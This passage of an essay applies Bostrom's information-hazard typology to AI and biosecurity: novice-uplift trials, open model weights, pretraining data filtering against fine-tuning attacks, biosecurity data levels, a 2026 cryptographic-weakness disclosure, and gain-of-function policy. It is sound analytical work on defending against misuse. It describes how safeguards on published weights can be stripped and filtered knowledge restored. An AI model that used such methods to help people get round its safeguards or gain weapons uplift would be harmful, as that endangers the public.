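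Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). On the easiest of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

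So few people finished that the main result is compatible with AI access helping a lot, hindering a lot or making no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that models don't help beginners, but good evidence that the work is harder than experts had thought.

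Both trials used models from about the same time, so better AI can't explain the gap between their results. The likelier reason is that one tested participants' answers and the other tested their laboratory work. Participants in the laboratory could get clear instructions for growing cells, but for another task the models often gave them the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, mistakes that a beginner can't easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits Bostrom's idea of a template hazard, in which people copy something that nobody has put into words. Anyone who screens only text for hazards could therefore overlook a good demonstration video.

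Models from mid-2025 are far behind those of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. Their trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Nobody has published a comparable trial with current models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies of human participants, and the other two wet-lab trials it lists had only eight and ten people.

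Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer, small trial that tested whether Beam, the company's new model, gave novices more help planning the reconstruction of a virus than Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Beam gave less help in this sample, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Another available model is a sensible baseline when deciding whether to release Beam, because the comparison shows what the release would add. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, each increase in danger can look small while the total keeps growing.

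### Are a model's weights data or a technology?

A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and only let people send queries to the model. Others publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. If a model could help someone make a weapon, publishing its weights would be hazardous, but it isn't obvious which category applies.

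Model weights are arguably a data hazard because they are a file. A spy can steal them, anyone with a copy can make more, and a developer who has published them can't get them back. They are also as specific as a blueprint, and a general idea of how a model works can't replace them.

On the other hand, model weights differ from a blueprint because nobody can learn to make a virus by reading them. The weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and what they do then depends on the user's questions and tools. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard also requires the information to be true. A genome sequence is true of a particular virus, but it is hard to say what a list of weights is true of. In these respects, a model is more like a DNA synthesis machine than a DNA sequence.

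Model weights are both data and a technology, because people can copy and send them like any other file and use them as a tool. Bostrom's typology allows for this, since one thing can be both a data hazard and a development hazard. Classifying weights only as data would encourage people to search them for dangerous facts and overlook the model's ability to work out new ones. Classifying them only as a technology would encourage people to rely on controls designed for machines, such as inspections and export licenses, which do little once a file is on the open internet.

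Publishing a model's weights also changes which safeguards can work. A company that runs a model itself can screen questions and answers, so it keeps some control over each disclosure. Once the weights are public, as Sandbrink points out, anyone can remove the safeguards and share the altered version.

### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

If the danger were only in the facts a model has learned, developers could deal with it by leaving those facts out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. A program first searched every document for suspicious keywords. One version of the filter removed every document with two or more of these keywords, about 8 per cent of the main training text. In another version, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and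 kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on fairly harmless questions about dual-use biology to avoid working with truly dangerous material. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards added after a model's original training usually fail within a few hundred.

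This is a modest barrier in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text to train on may be a bigger obstacle. The collection they used and its test questions cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

This may be why they released their models but not the documents that the filter had removed. Those documents were already public, as part of a large collection of web text. Publishing them as a separate set would still have saved an attacker the trouble of finding them, which makes the set a good example of an attention hazard.

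The experiment also shows that a model's weights hold abilities as well as data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it well, even though filtering had removed the facts. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and such a passage combined.

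O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model would add little danger, because anyone who can find the passage could read it without the model's help. Zhang's trial gives some reason to doubt this. The novices without AI could search the whole internet but still did much worse than those with models, perhaps because understanding a passage is harder than finding it.

Later work has strengthened the barrier. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out and also actively suppressed it during training. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge in a model of a billion weights as after filtering alone.

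Filters can also remove too much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents loses good text. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering could reduce a model's information hazards but would do little about an artificial intelligence hazard that comes from the model's own goals.

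### Grading data by what a model could learn from it

Biological design tools learn from sequences and measurements instead of prose, and some developers have filtered this data too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of ESM3-open, a model that generates proteins, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data, much as Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of many viruses. But filtering achieves little if others can download the excluded data and train the model on it. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) therefore propose controlling the data themselves, using five Biosecurity Data Levels.

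| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the great majority of biological data, with no restrictions) |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| 2 | How viruses that might cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection |
| 3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect people more contagious, more harmful or harder to treat |
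| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains |

These levels depend on what an AI model could learn from information, whereas earlier classifications depend on what a human reader could do with it. A terrorist may learn nothing from a table of ten thousand laboratory measurements, but a model trained on it may still learn which changes make a virus more contagious. The levels also cover measurements that may be harmless individually but dangerous as a collection, which reviewers of single papers miss.

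When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on data from viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting others that it had not seen. This is some evidence for controlling this kind of data, but it also shows how an outsider who has the data could undo a developer's precautions.

Bloomfield and colleagues put measurements of what viruses do on higher levels than plain genetic sequences, on the stated assumption that a virus's behavior will be hard to predict from its sequence alone. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If models become good at this, people could learn much of the dangerous knowledge from level 1 data, and the levels would need revision.

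The proposal covers only newly created data, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly does the most good. For the most hazardous data, they suggest secure computing centers where approved scientists run their programs on the data and take away only checked results. A scientist who trained a model on such data could not take the weights out. Treating the weights as if they still contained the data is sensible, because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. The rule would also prevent the model itself from spreading, whether or not it can reproduce any of the data.

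### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Filters and data controls can't remove knowledge that nobody has yet. In a joint statement on 5 December (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*), OpenAI and Anthropic announced that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet have mathematical weaknesses, which each company had discovered on its own while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always been there. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

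The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, which were the most obvious data hazard. But they revealed that the weaknesses exist, which is an idea hazard because people search harder for something they know is there. The news that two companies had found weaknesses separately increased this hazard, since it suggests that anyone with a good enough model could do the same.

The announcement was also an attention hazard. It said that the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Organizations needed to know this to choose what to switch to, but attackers could also use it to rule out those algorithms in their search.

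Actions can also reveal information, which Bostrom calls a signaling hazard. OpenAI and Anthropic moved their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, so outsiders can infer that they take the findings seriously. They did not publish exactly when they made the discoveries, perhaps because the dates would help outsiders judge how capable the unreleased models are. The announcement also made both companies more attractive to thieves, and they say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

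The wording of the warnings also mattered. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, called the discoveries and progress in quantum computing a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies jointly said that advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Both statements can be true because a serious danger may take years to arrive, but someone who read only one could easily panic or do nothing. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tried to prevent both reactions. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, he advised organizations with sensitive data to switch faster but keep a measured approach.

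The transfer modes describe the announcement quite well, but they are less helpful for judging how long the secret will last. In 1940 Szilard's circle could keep the measurement of carbon from Germany because German scientists made their own measurement and got it wrong. Another laboratory may be able to repeat the discoveries of 2026 just by building a model of similar ability and asking it to look for them. Withholding a method protects people until that happens, which could be soon. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Besides withholding the discoveries, they are adding safeguards so that their own models won't help users develop new attacks.

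Even a short delay is valuable if defenders use it. But some harm may be impossible to undo, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, according to the NSA. An adversary that learned the method might be able to read old messages even after everyone had switched to new encryption. This is an enemy hazard. The chance that others will find the same weaknesses as AI improves is a development hazard, and secrecy reduces that chance much less.

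Keeping the details secret also left outsiders guessing which algorithms were weak, a drawback that Bostrom's typology leaves out. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* quotes a security executive who thought the NSA's advice was a response to a rumor that AI had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method.

Other readers connected the warning with the wrong research. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, and MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* presented the NSA's warning as a result of it. The joint statement says the weaknesses are unrelated to that work. The confusion could have done harm, because it cast doubt on the standards that everyone was supposed to adopt. Experts quoted by the Free Press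 Journal said the published attack was far from practical, and one noted that organizations that stopped switching would be left with older and weaker methods. Bostrom's definition excludes false beliefs, so a reviewer who counted only information hazards would consider the dangers of disclosure but miss the rumors that secrecy can cause.

In July, Anthropic had chosen to publish similar details. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In form, these details were as much a data hazard as the ones the company withheld in December, but the July attacks didn't affect any system in use.

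## Do the categories help people decide what to publish or build?

The main practical reason to classify hazards is that different kinds may need different remedies. An author can cut a dangerous sequence from a paper, but this does little good if readers can work out the missing details from the general idea.

Bostrom's 2011 paper ends with a survey of remedies, of which secrecy is only one. When the danger comes from partial information, the best remedy may be more information. Used-car buyers, for example, could safely pay a fair price for a good car if every seller had to show an inspection report. Changing an institution can also help. If the state paid for everyone's health care, it would no longer matter that customers knew more about their genes than insurers did. A different format or setting can address distraction hazards and some biasing hazards. Someone who dreads spoilers can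 stop reading film reviews. The best response is often to do nothing, because society may invest too little in finding and sharing information even after counting all the hazards.

This advice is less specific for the most serious dangers. For a development hazard, for example, the first question is whether to do the research at all, since withholding single papers can't stop a field. Bostrom describes two attitudes without choosing between them. One is to ask which fields society should promote, leave alone or impede, and to include outsiders in the decision because scholars tend to favor their own subjects. The other is to keep supporting free inquiry because of its past benefits and the dangers of trying to control it.

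### Three disputes over dangerous biology

Lewis and colleagues examined three cases in which people had to decide what to do with worrying results. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published an experiment on mousepox, a relative of smallpox. They had added a gene that affects the immune system, and the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but someone might try the same change on smallpox.

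The Australian government thought publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing how dangerous the result could be. Critics thought the information could only endanger society. Other researchers at the same institution argued that nobody should have attempted the experiment because its result was predictable. Some experts credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone might not stop smallpox, which prompted work on drugs against it.

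The bird flu virus H5N1 killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2018, but it did not spread reliably from person to person. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his Dutch laboratory had made it contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. A US advisory board advised against publishing the papers in full. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, flu researchers then voluntarily halted such work for about a year to give the scientific community time. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared that year. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for similar experiments.

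The two sides never settled the argument. Opponents feared that publishing the sequences would make it much easier to engineer a damaging strain. Supporters answered that health agencies need to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Publishing less would hamper attackers but leave people less prepared if the virus evolved this ability naturally. The board could still advise on a data hazard, but the altered viruses already existed by the time it saw the papers, so no decision about publication could remove the risk of a laboratory accident.

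In 2013, researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, and reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralize it. At their request, the journal let them withhold the genetic sequence because there was no known antidote. Withholding it slowed the search for an antidote by severely limiting the number of groups that could look for one. When other laboratories received the bacterium, they found that the toxin was a hybrid resembling known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it, which removed the main reason for withholding the sequence.

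The researchers withheld the data but published the alarming claim that the toxin had no antidote. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so this false claim falls outside it, but outsiders could hardly have shown that the claim was false without the material. Lewis and colleagues think the worst realistic outcome was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, so at least limited disclosure may have been better. They set a higher bar for publishing the mousepox work, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization.

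All three disputes involved a data hazard, and few participants would have denied it. The participants disagreed about how likely misuse was and how much good the information would do, and calling the information a data hazard could not settle either question.

### How much does one piece of information add?

Lewis and colleagues offer several rules of thumb for estimating how dangerous information is. Information is highly dangerous only if it makes people much more able to do harm than widely available information already does. When a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish, and this may be a practical skill that nobody has written down. Any one piece is less dangerous if many others are still missing.

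Suppose an attack requires five pieces of knowledge. An attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of four pieces, but only a 5 per cent chance of finding the fifth. The chance of finding all five is about 3.3 per cent. Publishing one of the easy pieces raises it to 3.6 per cent, while publishing the hard one raises it to 66 per cent. If two of the five pieces were hard, publishing one of those two would raise the chance only from about 0.2 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

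Information is also more dangerous when it substitutes for something attackers lack, such as money or trained staff, so how much it helps depends on who the likely attackers are. Even with perfect knowledge, only a state or something like one can build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person can exploit a flaw in banking software. The same biological information may be dangerous if a hostile state learns it and harmless if a terrorist does. The danger can also grow as techniques get cheaper, so Lewis and colleagues advise authors to forecast how it will change. Nobody did this well for the smallpox genome.

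Their last rule is to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophe usually does more harm than overestimating one. They add that information clarifying the danger is very valuable. These two pieces of advice conflicted in the botulinum case, where caution about the sequence made it harder for others to clarify the danger. Caution works better with a plan for ending the uncertainty, such as giving the material to a few other laboratories at once.

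On this view, the aim of disclosure is to help good actors as much as possible relative to bad ones. That can mean limited disclosure, such as vetting people who ask for the data or publishing a result without pointing out how someone could misuse it.

### When does publication help defenders more?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) studied this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether attackers and defenders would get the knowledge without publication, and whether each could understand and apply it. Defenders also have to turn the knowledge into protection, which depends on how much effort they can put into finding a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to deliver to everyone at risk.

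Publishing software flaws often favors defenders, because the company that wrote a program can usually fix it and send the fix to millions of users. Computer security researchers have therefore made a tradition of disclosing flaws, often after giving the company time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply adopting this tradition. A program that makes convincing fake recordings exploits people's trust in what they see and hear, which no company can fix with a software update.

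Whether publication reduces harm depends partly on how many targets get the solution. Suppose that harm is proportional to the number of capable attackers and to the share of targets that are still unprotected. If publication triples the number of attackers, it reduces harm only if more than two thirds of the targets get protection. A software company might achieve this within weeks, but building owners with the master-key locks that Blaze showed were weak had to pay for new hardware. Much of the damage may also occur before the protection arrives. This is a reason to warn defenders first, as OpenAI and Anthropic did by reporting their cryptographic discoveries to the US government.

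Shevlane and Dafoe's questions are more useful than Bostrom's categories to an author deciding what to publish, because the questions are about who would use the information and for what purpose.

### Why the least cautious person decides

Even a good method of judging can fail when several people use it separately. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when any member of a well-meaning group can act alone and the members judge the action differently. The most optimistic member then acts, and is more likely than the others to have underestimated the harm.

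Suppose ten laboratories make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If they published only when a majority judged it safe, the chance of publication would be about one in 7,000. Voting helps much less when the laboratories make the same mistakes. If all ten rely on the same expert, who has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of publication is 10 per cent with or without a vote.

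Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If publication would do good, and each of the ten laboratories has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, at least one will block it about 65 per cent of the time.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to one another, vote, or at least consider why others have held back. Szilard attempted such coordination with his plan for physicists to exchange papers privately, but Joliot's refusal was enough to undo most of it.

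### How American categories became rules

American officials have used categories of risky research for two decades. In 2004, a committee of the National Research Council listed seven "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread. Policies from 2012 and 2014 required special oversight of research that could have any of seven similar effects, but only if it involved one of fifteen listed pathogens and toxins. Guidance from 2017 added reviews of work that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen.

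Lewis and colleagues objected that hazardous work could easily fall outside the 2014 definition. Their mousepox case is an example, because the virus wasn't on the list.

New US rules in 2024 increased the number of studies that needed special review. They were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), reprinted from the journal *Science*. In May 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen new and more dangerous properties, according to its *Implementation Update*.

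The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. Its seven outcomes are almost the same as those in the 2012 policy. They include making an agent more harmful, disrupting immunity to it, changing which species or tissues it infects, and re-creating an extinct one. But the new policy covers any biological agent, and it bans federal funding where the old policies mostly required oversight. The ban applies to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the outcomes, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". If research only has the potential to lead to such an outcome, a new independent board must review it before an agency can fund it.

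Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new policy as a change from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences. The policy includes information hazards among those consequences but doesn't define the term. Including them could matter for a case like mousepox, where the danger to people came almost entirely from what they could learn about smallpox from the experiment.

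The table applies the definitions of 2014 and 2026 to the three disputes.

| Case | 2014 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Outside, because the virus was not listed | Probably inside, if reviewers count the lesson about smallpox as a harm |
| H5N1 | Inside, so it needed special oversight | Inside, so it can't receive federal funding |
| Botulinum toxin H | Probably outside, because nobody had enhanced the toxin | Probably outside, for the same reason |

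Dropping the list therefore closes one gap, but the definition still misses hazardous discoveries in nature, where no experiment made anything worse. Scientists who unexpectedly find that their work may meet the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, but by then they may already have learned something dangerous.

The policy applies mostly before publication, and only suggests that journal editors consider stricter review of worrying manuscripts. It exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. Someone can therefore use AI to design an agent that the policy might not allow them to make with federal money.

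Privately funded research is another gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no single federal law governs laboratory safety and security, and that federal rules mostly do not cover private work. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must also report dangerous privately funded work, but stopping all such work would require new legislation.

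Agencies also had to write detailed guidance. The policy gives them 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Trump's 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous research stays in force until the guidance and the review procedures exist. On 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarized the policy without mentioning any agency guidance, which is a weak sign that the suspension was continuing.

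Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspension covers 40 projects. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall, a co-author of Lewis and colleagues' paper, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, warns in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into detecting and treating disease.

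A category broad enough to include mousepox research will also include a lot of research that poses little danger. Reviewers can narrow it by judging each project sensibly, but then the outcome depends heavily on who the reviewers are.

### Would two assessors agree?

No published study seems to have tested whether different people, working separately, put the same cases into the same categories of Bostrom's typology or its rivals. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking several assessors to classify the same fifty papers separately and comparing their answers. They would have to allow for chance, because two assessors who each flagged 10 per cent of the papers at random would still agree on 82 per cent of them on average.

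The votes on H5N1 offer a little indirect evidence. In 2011 the US advisory board unanimously opposed full publication. In March 2012 its members voted 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's paper. New information and changes to the paper can explain part of the reversal, but the members still disagreed about the same manuscript. But they were voting on whether to publish, so they may have agreed about the type of hazard.

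Under the 2026 policy, the White House science office and other agencies may compare how different funders apply the rules. Each year, the new board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that the definitions did not apply. Publishing the rates of disagreement would help other reviewers without revealing anything dangerous.

### What secrecy costs

Crawford and colleagues' guide covers the risks of sharing information, but they believe people concerned about catastrophic risks often neglect the risks of not sharing it. One is that dangerous work continues because nobody outside hears about it and can step in. In the early 1970s, Janet Mertz, a graduate student, told other students about her laboratory's plan to use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. The biologist Robert Pollack then reminded her supervisor, Paul Berg, that the virus caused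 tumors in small animals. The laboratory had not fully thought through the dangers before that conversation.

Secrecy can also hide a crime. Members of the Rajneeshee cult poisoned people in Oregon with salmonella, and the source became known only after one of the cult's leaders publicly voiced concern and asked for an investigation of its laboratory. When companies split laboratory work among contractors who know little about the whole project, each contractor may complete a harmless-looking step without realizing that the result is dangerous. Secrecy can also deter talented newcomers, who may see no sign that anyone is working on the problem.

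Crawford and colleagues saw people use the label "info hazard" to end discussions even when the information was already available. Such discussions may then move to places with no rules. More precise categories could help because they let people give a reason without revealing the secret. If someone says that a method is a data hazard that would mainly help unskilled attackers, others can question whether unskilled attackers could use it, which they can't do if the person only says "info hazard".

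In *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay that Bostrom quotes, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that insiders owe much of their status and power to their access to classified information, so they unsurprisingly consider publication dangerous. He also thought that a country that unilaterally chose openness, at least in peacetime, would become militarily stronger. The secret measurement of carbon in 1940 is some evidence against this view, since the United States was still at peace then, although Europe was not.

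Bostrom agrees that outsiders often have reason to be skeptical, because restrictions on information have often served special interests. But an insider's motive doesn't show that a particular secret is harmless. Scientists have motives for openness too, because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, universities seldom grant tenure for papers that scientists withhold. Since both groups have their own motives, neither should be the only judge.

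### An information hazard that favors openness

Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising policy of openness is itself a type of information hazard, a norm hazard. Scientists report their results honestly, and readers trust them, partly because each expects others to do the same. If scientists make convenient exceptions, or excuse one another too readily, they may weaken the norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting.

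Someone who accepts this argument can acknowledge every harm in Bostrom's typology and still oppose secrecy. Withholding one sequence might do more good than harm, but a habit of withholding results could cause more harm than it prevents. This fits the definition of a norm hazard because the damage comes from people learning something true, that scientists conceal what they find. Hiding the exceptions to openness would only postpone the damage and probably make it worse when people found out.

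But norms can survive exceptions that people know about and understand. Bostrom lists anonymity for patients and voters among the commonly accepted exceptions to favoring knowledge. His argument therefore counts most against hidden or improvised exceptions, and much less against a narrow public rule that scientists can understand before they begin an experiment. So vague wording in a policy is a serious fault, even for those who want strict controls. Nobody has measured how many exceptions the norm of open publication can survive, so the argument doesn't show that there should be none.
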